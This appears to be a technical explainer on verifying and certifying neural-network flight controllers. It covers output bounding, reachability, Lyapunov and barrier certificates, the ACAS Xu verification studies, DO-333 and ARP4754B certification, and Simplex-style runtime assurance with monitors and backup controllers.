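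A policy that only tunes the gains of a conventional controller can preserve that controller's stability margins. Suppose a PID controller normally multiplies the pitch error by 1.8, and the loop becomes unstable at 5.4. If a hand-written limit keeps the policy's choice between 1.2 and 2.7, the gain margin is always at least 2. Gaudet (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets*, recommends this kind of limit for a missile interceptor because it would allow a certification procedure similar to today's. In simulation, however, a policy that moved the fins directly performed better. Designers should also limit how fast the gains change, because rapid switching between individually stable settings can still destabilise a loop.

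Even conventional stability margins do not prove that the real aircraft will be stable. Gaudet points out that a nonlinear aircraft can be unstable in a flight condition where its linear approximation passes every check, and that the real aerodynamics may differ from the simulated ones. Conventional and learned controllers therefore both need extensive simulation before a flight test.

Margins also describe only small disturbances around steady flight. For larger disturbances, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number similar to stored energy. If the number falls at every step until the aircraft reaches its target, the aircraft must settle there. For a stable linear loop, a standard calculation produces such a function. No equally general method exists for a neural policy, so the team has to search for a function and then prove that it works.

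### Bounding the output of a network

Some useful properties concern the network alone. A team might want to prove that the elevator command never exceeds 6 degrees for any pitch error from 0 to 10 degrees. Take a network with two units:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(e),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(e-4),\qquad u=h_1-h_2$$

The command $u$ follows the error $e$ up to 4 degrees and then stays at 4, so the property is true. The simplest way to prove it is to calculate the lowest and highest value of each unit and pass these intervals forward. The highest possible command combines the highest $h_1$ with the lowest $h_2$.

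| Pitch error $e$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Bounds on $u$ | Is $u \le 6$ proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 6 | −6 to 10 | No |
| 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 5 | Yes |
| 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 | 1 to 6 | −1 to 9 | No |

The bound of 10 in the top row is too high because it combines $h_1=10$, which requires an error of 10 degrees, with $h_2=0$, which requires an error of at most 4. Splitting the range lowers the bound because the mismatch shrinks with the width of each piece. If the verifier cuts the range from 5 to 10 into four equal pieces, the highest bound falls to 5.25 and the proof is complete.

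A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so $h_2 \ge e-4$ and therefore $u = e - h_2 \le 4$ over the whole range, with no splitting. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates this reasoning. It encloses each operation between two straight lines, combines the lines from the output back to the inputs, and splits any region where the resulting bounds are inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of regions at once. The tool also accepts smooth activation functions such as the one in Schulman and colleagues' PPO networks.

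Unlike structural coverage, this method would reveal the fault in the five-unit network. If a team tried to prove that the network's command is positive for every error between 1 and 10 degrees, the proof would fail, and the verifier could return 5 degrees as a counterexample.

### Following the aircraft over time

A command that looks safe can still lead to an unsafe flight, so engineers also need closed-loop verification, which covers the policy and the system it controls together. In reachability analysis, they start with a set of possible states, calculate a set that contains every possible next state, and repeat. If no set contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that many steps. If a new set also lies entirely inside the previous one, the system can't reach any state outside the sets already checked, so the proof holds for all time.

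Suppose each command removes a tenth of its own size from the pitch error:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - 0.1\,u_t$$

With the correct five-unit network, $u = e$, so the error shrinks by a tenth at every step. An error between 0 and 10 degrees is between 0 and 8.1 degrees two steps later. But if the verifier treats $e$ and $u$ as unrelated intervals, it calculates a range of −1 to 10 degrees after one step and −2 to 10.1 after two. The calculated range grows while the real error shrinks, so the proof fails even though the controller is sound. A 20-second flight has a thousand steps, so even a small overestimate at each step can make the final range too wide to be useful.

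An exact calculation would avoid false alarms, but no algorithm can always complete one for sufficiently general systems. When a proof fails, the team therefore does not know whether the policy is unsafe or the bounds are too loose.

### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

A certificate lets engineers prove a property of the whole flight by checking a single step. To prove stability around a target state $x^*$, they need a Lyapunov function $V$ that satisfies

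$$V(x^*)=0,\qquad V(x)>0 \text{ elsewhere},\qquad V(x_{t+1})\le(1-\kappa)\,V(x_t)$$

throughout a region that the aircraft cannot leave, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. For the correct network, the size of the pitch error will do: $V=|e|$ shrinks by a tenth at every step, so $\kappa=0.1$. The faulty network breaks the last condition at 5 degrees, where its command of −15 raises the error to 6.5. An aircraft that starts with an error of 10 degrees under this network ends up swinging between about 5.4 and 6.1 degrees for ever.

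A barrier function $h$ proves safety without requiring the aircraft to settle. It has to be at least zero in every permitted starting state and negative in every unsafe one. Wherever $h$ is at least zero, it must also satisfy

$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(x_t)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The aircraft can then approach the boundary but never cross it.

To keep the angle of attack below 14 degrees, $h$ usually has to account for how fast the angle is rising as well as the angle itself, because an aircraft at 13.9 degrees with its nose rising fast will pass 14 whatever the elevator does. For example, $h$ could be 14 minus the angle, minus the amount the angle would rise in half a second at its current rate.

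For complicated plants, researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate. A verifier checks the conditions, and any counterexample goes back into the training data. Nobody has to trust the second network's training, because a bad certificate fails the check. Barrier functions can also filter a policy's commands in flight.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) splits the proof into two steps. Engineers first use the equations of motion to prove that a range of commands is safe in each state. They then prove that the network's commands always stay within that range, which requires no further analysis of the motion. The paper applies the method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision.

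### The plant model returns

All these closed-loop methods need a model of the plant. Model-free training can use any simulator that produces one next state at a time, but a verifier needs equations that it can bound over a whole region, along with a limit on their error. A team that chose model-free learning to avoid such a model will still need one for a proof.

To include the error, engineers add a disturbance $w_t$ that covers gusts, sensor noise and everything the equations leave out:

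$$e_{t+1} = e_t - 0.1\,u_t + w_t$$

With the correct network, the error $e_t$ and the disturbance $w_t$ satisfy $|e_{t+1}| \le 0.9\,|e_t| + |w_t|$. If the disturbance never exceeds 1 degree per step, an error that starts within 10 degrees stays there, because $0.9 \times 10 + 1 = 10$. Li and colleagues give the general rule that $V$ stays below a limit $\rho$ as long as $v/\kappa \le \rho$, where $v$ is the most the disturbance can add to $V$ in a step.

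If ice on the wings raises the true disturbance to 1.5 degrees, the error could climb towards 15 degrees. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption about the disturbance would no longer hold for the aircraft. A fixed modelling error, such as the exaggerated propeller twist in Bøhn and colleagues' simulator, also uses up part of the disturbance allowance, leaving less for gusts.

Gusts have no strict maximum, so the safety assessment still needs the probability that conditions exceed the bound. That is an improvement, because engineers can measure how often severe gusts occur but have no comparable way to measure how often an unexamined network will choose a bad command. The bounds on the other modelling errors have to come from flight data.

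### ACAS Xu: sound answers, unsafe encounters

The best-known attempt to verify a learned controller concerns the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Its version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, issues one of five horizontal advisories each second: a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second, or "clear of conflict".

The designers of ACAS X used an explicit model of how two aircraft might move, rather than model-free learning. They scored every advisory in every state with dynamic programming, which works backwards from later states to earlier ones. For ACAS Xu, the table of scores took up more than 2 gigabytes even after heavy thinning, too much for typical avionics. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the scores in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The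 previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network to use.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could prove properties of these networks. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The solver adjusts values until they fit the equations, and it considers the on and off cases separately only for units whose values it has to correct repeatedly. Often it needed to do this for only about a tenth of the units.

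The researchers tested ten properties. They proved for 42 networks that an intruder directly ahead never produces "clear of conflict", which took about 11 minutes per network on average. Checking another property, about the score given to "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on four more. Later tools are much faster. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that the organisers set a limit of 116 seconds for each of 186 checks based on the same properties.

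Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead asked whether the aircraft avoid each other. They made the task easy for the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

They worked backwards from the collisions:

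1. Divide all states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally, at the same altitude, into about 1.27 million groups.
2. For each group, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on them, keeping only the states where the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
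4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

Reaching that distance means a complete encounter ends in a near-collision. The search usually found such an encounter in less than a minute, and the near-collision also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed the encounter on the original networks without rounding. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path.

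The method also proved safety under narrower conditions. When the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second, the version with rounded inputs was safe in all 3.7 million cases. The check took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. At 964 feet a second, the original networks again allowed a collision.

Random simulation would probably have missed that case. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft were converging in altitude and found about seven collisions. In all of them, the protected aircraft was flying at 343 feet per second or less.

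These results show why proofs about single outputs are not enough, since a network can respond correctly to an intruder straight ahead and still steer into a collision over the following minute. However, the networks were made from an early prototype, not the ACAS Xu standard that the industry later adopted. The results also don't show that the prototype did more harm than good, because a system can prevent many collisions and still cause a few.

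### Comparing a network with its table

Since the ACAS networks copy a table, engineers can also check directly for copying errors. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* does this for two simplified research versions of the system, one horizontal and one vertical. The method runs each network on every entry in its table and stores the entries the network gets wrong in a small correction table. In operation, the software checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

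| | Horizontal version | Vertical version |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, each with three layers of 100 units | 9, each with five layers of 100 units |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total size with corrections | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |
| Average time per advisory on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

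The combined system agrees with the table at every entry, however inaccurate the networks are, because a less accurate network only needs a larger correction table. Overfitting, normally a fault in machine learning, is desirable here because the networks are trained on every entry. The paper therefore argues that the method meets EASA's demand for a generalisation bound, with a gap of exactly zero.

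The guarantee that the software matches the table holds only at the table's grid points. Between them, the software rounds to the nearest entry, and nobody has proved that this rounding is harmless. The horizontal version also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. A table covering the full ACAS Xu conditions would need about 1.2 billion entries per network. More fundamentally, software that matches a table perfectly also reproduces any dangerous advice in it, so the match doesn't prove that the closed-loop system is safe.

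The elevator policy has no such table. Dividing each of its seven inputs into 40 values would give about 160 billion combinations. A modern graphics processor could run the small network on all of them within hours, but without correct angles to compare against, a team could check only rules that partly specify the correct angle.

### What current tools can handle

Closed-loop proof quickly becomes harder as the number of state variables increases. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, explain that the number of points in a simple grid check of a certificate grows exponentially. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 checks and seven need 100 trillion, which would take about three years at a million checks a second. Splitting only the difficult regions saves much of this work but does not remove the problem. *Science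 of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, identifies serious scalability problems as the main drawback of formal verification.

Calculating the probability of a violation is also harder than finding out whether one exists. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on this probability for the ACAS Xu networks. A competing method based on splitting ran out of time on every network in the comparison. An assessor who wants a probability for a fault tree would need such bounds for whole flights instead of single advisories.

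Recent closed-loop results come mostly from small systems. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) verified learned controllers for cruise control, two-dimensional spacecraft docking and a car moving on a flat surface. The cruise-control problem has only two state variables, the distance to the car in front and the relative speed. The proofs for this problem hold for all time. Producing them, including repairing the controller, took from a few seconds to a few minutes, depending on how much information about unavoidable crashes the tool started with.

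The car controller had completed 1,000 simulated runs without a failure. By the zero-failure rule, that record excludes only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. The verifier found a possible violation after three steps, which may have been a rare real failure or a result of loose bounds. The team changed the controller's command in 39 small regions of the state space, and the proof then succeeded. The whole process took 42 seconds.

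### Repairing a policy that fails

The tool ReachECO repairs a controller when a proof fails. It first looks for a different command at the step where the problem appears. That step may be too late, for example if a car is already going too fast to brake in time, so the tool goes back one step at a time until it finds a command after which every possible continuation is safe. It then combines the corrections, makes sure they don't conflict, and runs the proof again. If it can't find a repair that works from the start, it reports "unknown".

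The method works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each, so correcting one cell leaves the commands in all the others unchanged. Ordinary retraining does not guarantee this. With information about which states made a crash unavoidable, the method changed about 8% of the cruise controllers' behaviour, whereas retraining the same controllers on their failures changed 97%.

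Local repair would make retesting after a change easier, because engineers could show exactly where the new version differs. They would still have to recheck any flight that passes through a repaired cell, since a new command there leads to different states. Applying the method to the elevator policy would require a controller divided into cells and a proof in more dimensions. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to such systems the most important remaining challenge.

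### What a proof counts for in certification

In aviation, DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, already lets an applicant use proofs as evidence in place of many reviews and some tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports as true a property that could be false. The applicant must also justify every assumption and still run tests on the actual flight hardware.

Soundness is a practical concern for network verifiers. The original Reluplex program used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and its developers acknowledged that their checks on rounding error did not guarantee soundness. The verification competition penalizes wrong answers. A team that relied on a verifier without checking its output would have to qualify the verifier. Bak and Tran's method reduces the soundness problem for the network itself, because it only runs the network and does not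 analyze its layers.

If proofs replace tests, DO-333 also requires other evidence in place of structural coverage. The applicant has to show that the proofs cover each requirement fully, that the set of requirements is complete, that outputs depend only on the inputs they should, and that the program contains no unwanted code. For the elevator policy, the obstacle is showing that the requirements are complete. The team could earn credit for proving that the command never exceeds its limit, but a set of such limits does not define the right command in every state. The ACAS networks are in a better position because their table defines the right command in every state.

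A team could also prove that the code running the network never reads outside its memory, always finishes in time, and performs exactly the arithmetic that the parameters define. AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. They are worth having, but they would not catch the fault in the five-unit network, whose code correctly computes a command of −15 degrees when the aircraft needs 5.

A closed-loop proof addresses that fault, but it belongs mainly to the system-level work under ARP4754B. The engineers who approve it will have to examine the plant model and its error bounds as closely as the proof itself.

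## Can a conventional monitor and backup controller carry the safety argument?

A closed-loop proof has to account for everything the elevator network might command. Engineers can avoid most of that work with runtime assurance, which leaves the network unproved and adds conventional equipment that takes over before a bad command does harm. The safety trips on the X-62A and the Safety Cage on InnoCube both work this way, but the X-62A also carried safety pilots, and InnoCube is an uncrewed satellite. For an airliner, the manufacturer would have to show that the added equipment keeps the aircraft safe even if the network is badly wrong.

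### The Simplex architecture

Most runtime assurance follows a design from the 1990s called Simplex. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Sha, who helped develop Simplex, explains the principle with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow, simple and verified. The computer runs the fast program, checks in a single pass that the list is in order, and runs the slow one if the answer is wrong or late. As long as the fast program can only rearrange the list, the final result is correct however many mistakes that program contains.

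A controller needs a different check, because nobody can say whether a single elevator command is correct. Simplex therefore checks the state that the command leads to. It has an untrusted controller, a trusted backup controller, a trusted monitor and a switch, which follows this rule:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{learned}} & \text{if the backup could still recover after this command} \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

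A machine can be beyond recovery before any harm has occurred. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from the Air Force Research Laboratory, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time.

The monitor can recognise recoverable states in two ways. In the *explicit* method, engineers calculate the full set of these states in advance. This leaves little computing to do in operation, but the calculation becomes intractable for complicated machines. In the *implicit* method, the monitor simulates the backup controller from the predicted next state and accepts the command only if the simulated run ends somewhere safe. This method is easier to build, but its predictions become less accurate further ahead.

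F-16s have used the implicit method since 2014, with the human pilot as the untrusted controller. Their Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the system rolled the wings level and pulled up. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

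The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement for software. According to Sha, its normal controller is complex and optimised, while a secondary controller uses the simpler control laws of the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. Simplex is still the standard proposal for learned controllers. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues use it as the runtime layer of their research agenda in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026).

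### When the monitor has to act

Suppose a learned policy drives a car towards a stationary obstacle at 10 metres a second. The backup applies the brakes, which slow the car by 5 metres per second squared, and it takes 0.2 seconds from the monitor's decision until the brakes bite. With speed $v$, delay $t_d$ and braking rate $b$, the car needs

$$D = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 2 + 10 = 12 \text{ metres}$$

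to stop. The monitor must therefore act while at least 12 metres remain.

That figure depends on perfect sensors, good brakes and a policy that keeps the speed constant during the delay. If any of these assumptions might be wrong, the monitor has to act earlier.

| What the monitor allows for | Distance reading at which it must act |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the original assumptions | 12.0 m |
| Distance reads up to 1 m too long, speed up to 0.5 m/s too low | 14.1 m |
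| Brakes give only 4 m/s² | 14.5 m |
| Both | 16.9 m |
| Both, and the policy accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 18.6 m |

If the brakes have weakened to 4 metres per second squared and the monitor still waits until 12 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres a second. The monitor's program would have worked perfectly, but engineers would have given it the wrong number.

Because of the extra margin, a monitor set to 18.6 metres will also brake in many situations where a car in good condition has more than six metres to spare. Better sensors and regular brake checks can reduce the margin needed, which gives the policy more freedom without changing the policy itself.

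### Filters that correct commands

Simplex leaves the policy in full control until the last moment, then abruptly switches all control to the backup controller. Other designs change the policy's individual commands as little as possible.

A *shield* enforces rules about sequences of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) expresses these rules in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "next". Its example rules include never letting the water in a tank fall below 1 litre and keeping a valve open for at least three seconds once it has been opened.

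Suppose both rules apply to one tank, whose valve can drain it by up to a litre a second. If the policy opens the valve when the tank holds 3 litres, the second rule keeps it open until the tank may be empty. The shield therefore has to forbid opening the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres, although a level of 3 litres breaks neither rule.

A program finds such restrictions by treating the problem as a game in which the environment moves, for example by draining the tank at the fastest rate, and the controller responds. The program works out the states from which the controller can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then blocks any action that would leave those states. It can give the policy a list of allowed actions before each choice, or check the choice afterwards and replace it if necessary.

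A practical advantage of this approach, described in *Follow the STARs* (2025), is that a shield treats the policy as a black box. The game still needs a model of the surroundings. Alshiekh and colleagues allow a coarse one with a limited number of states, provided it includes everything the real surroundings could do. A coarse model suits valves and traffic lights, but for an aircraft's continuous motion, a shield built from one may forbid most useful flying.

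For continuous motion, engineers more often use a *control barrier function*. The barrier functions in the previous section proved that a finished controller was safe. Here the same idea works as a filter. Let $h(x)$ be at least zero in every state that the filter allows, and let the machine's motion follow $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command. At every step, the filter solves a quadratic programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly:

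$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{learned}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

The filter searches for the command closest to the policy's choice, among those the actuators can deliver ($U$), that does not let $h$ fall too fast. Because the function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases with $h$, $h$ may fall quickly far from the boundary but may not fall at all at the boundary. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) introduced this form of the condition because earlier versions did not let $h$ fall anywhere, which restricted the machine even when it was far from danger. The paper demonstrated the new form in simulation on cruise control and lane keeping.

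For the braking car, leave out the delay and let $h$ be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, $h = d - v^2/2b$. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the condition becomes a limit on acceleration:

$$a \le b\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right)$$

| Distance at 10 m/s | Distance left after an emergency stop, $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
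| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the policy commands a constant speed, the filter starts to brake gently at 20 metres. A Simplex monitor with the same assumptions would do nothing until 10 metres and then brake fully. Full braking always satisfies the filter's condition, so the programme always has a solution. For a more complicated machine, engineers have to prove that every allowed state has at least one available command that satisfies the condition.

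The guarantee also weakens when the model is inexact. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances the filter keeps the machine only within a set somewhat larger than intended. In the example, an error that reduces $h$ by up to half a metre per second could push $h$ down to −0.5 metres, and holding even that limit requires some braking force in reserve. Designers can allow for the overshoot by moving the boundary.

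A filter can also leave a machine safe but stuck, a problem that *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) addresses. Suppose a robot heads for a goal behind a wide, flat wall. The filter removes the part of each command that points into the wall, so the robot slides along the wall to the point nearest the goal and stays there. Unlike a delivery robot, an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air and wait for help.

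### How the learned part could carry a lower level

In airliners, less rigorously developed equipment already gives commands to more rigorously developed equipment. Sha describes a flight guidance system, certified only to Level C because of its complexity, that gives commands to a Level A autopilot. The overall flight control system still has to meet Level A.

When a catastrophic failure would require errors in two independent parts, ARP4754B allows designers to develop one part to DAL A and the other to at least DAL C, or both to DAL B. To be independent, the parts must perform different functions, so that one mistaken requirement doesn't defeat both, and have different designs, so that one programming error doesn't affect both. Developing the monitor and backup to DAL A could therefore lower the level required for the elevator network from DAL A to DAL C. The benefit is limited because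 DAL C still requires low-level requirements and statement coverage.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, goes further by covering "complex functions" not developed to accepted aviation standards, and it lists machine learning among the possible reasons. ASTM wrote it for uncrewed aircraft, though it may apply to some aspects of crewed ones. To use it for an airliner, a manufacturer would have to persuade the regulator to accept a network with less assurance than DAL C.

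F3269 surrounds the complex function with four trusted components:

- an input manager, which checks the incoming data
- a safety monitor, which detects dangerous behaviour
- one or more recovery functions, which act as backups
- a switch, which ensures that exactly one controller is in command.

The assurance level of these four depends partly on the harm that the complex function could cause. For the elevator network, the demand for DAL A therefore moves to conventional programs, for which engineers can write and trace requirements.

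A calculation shows why this could work. Suppose the network drives the aircraft to the edge of the recoverable region once in 100 hours, and the monitor and backup fail in one of every ten million such cases. If nothing links the two kinds of failure, the aircraft is lost at a rate of

$$10^{-2} \times 10^{-7} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour.}$$

By the zero-failure rule, a team could support the first figure with 300 hours of flying in which the monitor never has to act, which would take a few months instead of 342,000 years. Testing alone could not support the second figure, but that figure applies to a small program and a conventional control law, which suit DO-178C's methods and mathematical proof.

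Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent, and bad weather could easily cause both. Suppose the network fails only in severe gusts, which one flight in 10,000 meets, and the backup fails in one severe gust in 1,000 and never otherwise. Averaged over all flights, the backup still fails one time in ten million. But it is needed only in severe gusts, so the true loss rate is $10^{-2} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-5}$ per hour, 10,000 times the target. The team therefore has to test the backup in the conditions that make the network fail.

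Shared sensors create a similar link. If the vane that measures angle of attack freezes at 6 degrees, a network that relies on it may pull the nose up too far, and a monitor that reads the same vane will not detect the error. Astrobee's backup may have had this weakness when the first docking failed. The monitor needs its own vane or an estimate of the angle from other instruments. F3269 requires the input manager to check data against the machine's known behaviour and lets the recovery function use only data that have passed such checks.

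The backup must also be able to recover the aircraft in all conditions in which the network is allowed to fly. F3269 defines the system's coverage as the conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it, and forbids operation outside them. Suppose the monitor works at every speed, but engineers have verified the recovery function only above 130 knots. The network must then hand over control before the aircraft slows below 130 knots to land. Auto GCAS has comparable limits and does not activate during landing, during aerial refuelling or at very low speed.

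F3269 requires designers to count every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The change of controller also must not cause a dangerous jolt. A PID backup that kept adding up pitch errors while the network was in control could begin with a violent command, so designers have to reset or synchronize its running sum.

Finally, the network must not be able to interfere with the monitor or backup controller. Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple software, the simple software always runs on time, and it works correctly despite the other faults the design must tolerate. Otherwise, a network on the same computer could use processor time the monitor needs.

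### Training with and without the filter

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment on how filters affect learning, reported in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They trained 880 policies to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft, using PPO and soft actor-critic, several kinds of filter, and ten random seeds for each combination. They tested each finished policy 100 times, both with the filter and without it.

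In the docking task, the spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres a second. The filter enforces a speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft approaches. In the two-dimensional version with an implicit Simplex filter, PPO policies trained with the filter docked in 92% of tests with it on and 34% with it off.

This probably happens because the training program records the policy's command even when the filter overrides it. If the policy chooses a dangerous thrust and the filter substitutes a safe one, the program pairs the dangerous command with the good result, so the policy learns that the command was fine. Hamilton and colleagues also tried giving the policy a small penalty for each intervention, which narrowed the gap to 73% with the filter and 46% without it. The penalty worked better in the three-dimensional version,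 where the policies docked in 89% of tests with the filter and 92% without.

The success rate alone can hide a policy's reliance on its filter. The next table gives the PPO results for two-dimensional docking with an explicit Simplex filter. The last column shows how often the policy broke the speed limits with the filter off.

| How the policy trained | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Average steps over a limit, filter off |
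|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No filter, penalty for breaking a limit | 67% | 68% | 1 of 759 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Filter, penalty for each intervention | 88% | 89% | 1 of 703 |
| Filter's command recorded as the policy's own | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

The policies in the third row docked about as often without the filter as with it, but they were speeding for two-thirds of the flight, so their docking rate alone doesn't show that they were independent of the filter. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that a good reward generally mattered more than a filter during training, and that training with a filter always carries some risk of dependence. Whether dependence appeared also varied with the random seed.

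Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, instead added a filter after training. A PPO policy controlled the throttle of a simulated F-16 and had to hold a commanded airspeed at the end of each run. The filter predicted the next airspeed, added a margin based on past prediction errors, and searched for a throttle setting that would meet the requirement throughout the resulting range.

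In the hardest tests, the simulator had different aerodynamics from those in training, noisier sensors, a limited throttle and a sudden change of target speed. The policy alone met the requirement in 60% of 20 runs. A simple limit on how fast the throttle could move raised this to 75%, and the predictive filter raised it to 95%. But in easy conditions, the predictive filter increased the time the aircraft took to settle at a new speed from 2.3 to 6.3 seconds.

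This is good evidence that a filter can make a policy more robust without retraining, but it falls far short of a safety guarantee. One failure in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate above 20%. Beirami and Islam also set the margin to cover the next airspeed only 70% of the time, and they calibrated it in normal conditions. Only airspeed and engine power varied in the simulated aircraft, and missing the target speed by 2% is not in itself dangerous.

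### Machines with no safe fallback

Simplex requires a safe state that the backup controller can reach. A car can stop, and Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a fixed-wing aircraft can circle and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. A humanoid robot has no such state available if its balance controller has failed. In the tokamak, a monitor would have had to decide whether to switch controllers within about a millisecond.

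Hobbs and colleagues describe a partial solution. The backup can be a complicated or learned program, as long as a trusted monitor checks each escape plan before the machine relies on it. If the program fails to find a new plan, the machine carries out the last plan that passed. For a humanoid, the plan might be to kneel, and the monitor would block any step that would leave the robot unable to kneel. A trusted controller would still have to keep the robot balanced on the way down.

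The elevator network is an easier case, because conventional control laws already fly airliners. But this also makes it less clear why the aircraft needs the network. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance if a simple controller can meet the requirements, since the extra parts add cost and new ways to fail. The network therefore has to offer a real benefit, such as lower fuel consumption or a smoother ride, in conditions from which the conventional law can recover.

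### Hazards the monitor does not know about

A monitor that checks only speed and angle of attack will not stop a network from flying into a hillside while staying within those limits. Defenders of the approach can fairly reply that every controller depends on a complete hazard assessment, and that reviewers can at least read a monitor's list of limits. But omissions are more dangerous with a learned policy, because a network has a wider range of behaviour than a conventional control law and may do something that nobody thought to forbid, such as moving the elevator back and forth fast enough to wear out its actuator.

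The monitor's model of the machine can also become outdated. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha's *RSimplex* points out that physical damage changes how a machine responds, so a Simplex design for the undamaged machine may no longer work. Their version aims to handle physical and software failures together. The more cautious Auto GCAS does not act if a system it depends on has failed. This prevents it from pulling the aircraft the wrong way because of bad data, but it also removes the protection.

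Adding monitors creates conflicts between them. For example, an aircraft close to the ground may have to avoid both the terrain and a forbidden zone. One experimental system that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most critical threat first, as a pilot would, and may enter the forbidden zone as a result. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but that system would cost more and take longer to develop.

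### Interventions and lost performance

If the monitor intervenes too often, the backup controls the system most of the time and the benefit of learning disappears. *Learning When to Act* (2026) gives an example. Its policy normally chose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. In one pendulum variant with a fixed waiting time, the monitor intervened on 80.6% of steps, which in effect reduced the system to its conventional backup controller.

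The same experiments also show that a filter can improve performance. Without the filter and its penalty, the average time between commands for a simulated quadrotor fell from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds, so the controller sent commands more often. The quadrotor also strayed further from its target. A filter's effect on performance therefore depends on its design and on how the policy trained with it.

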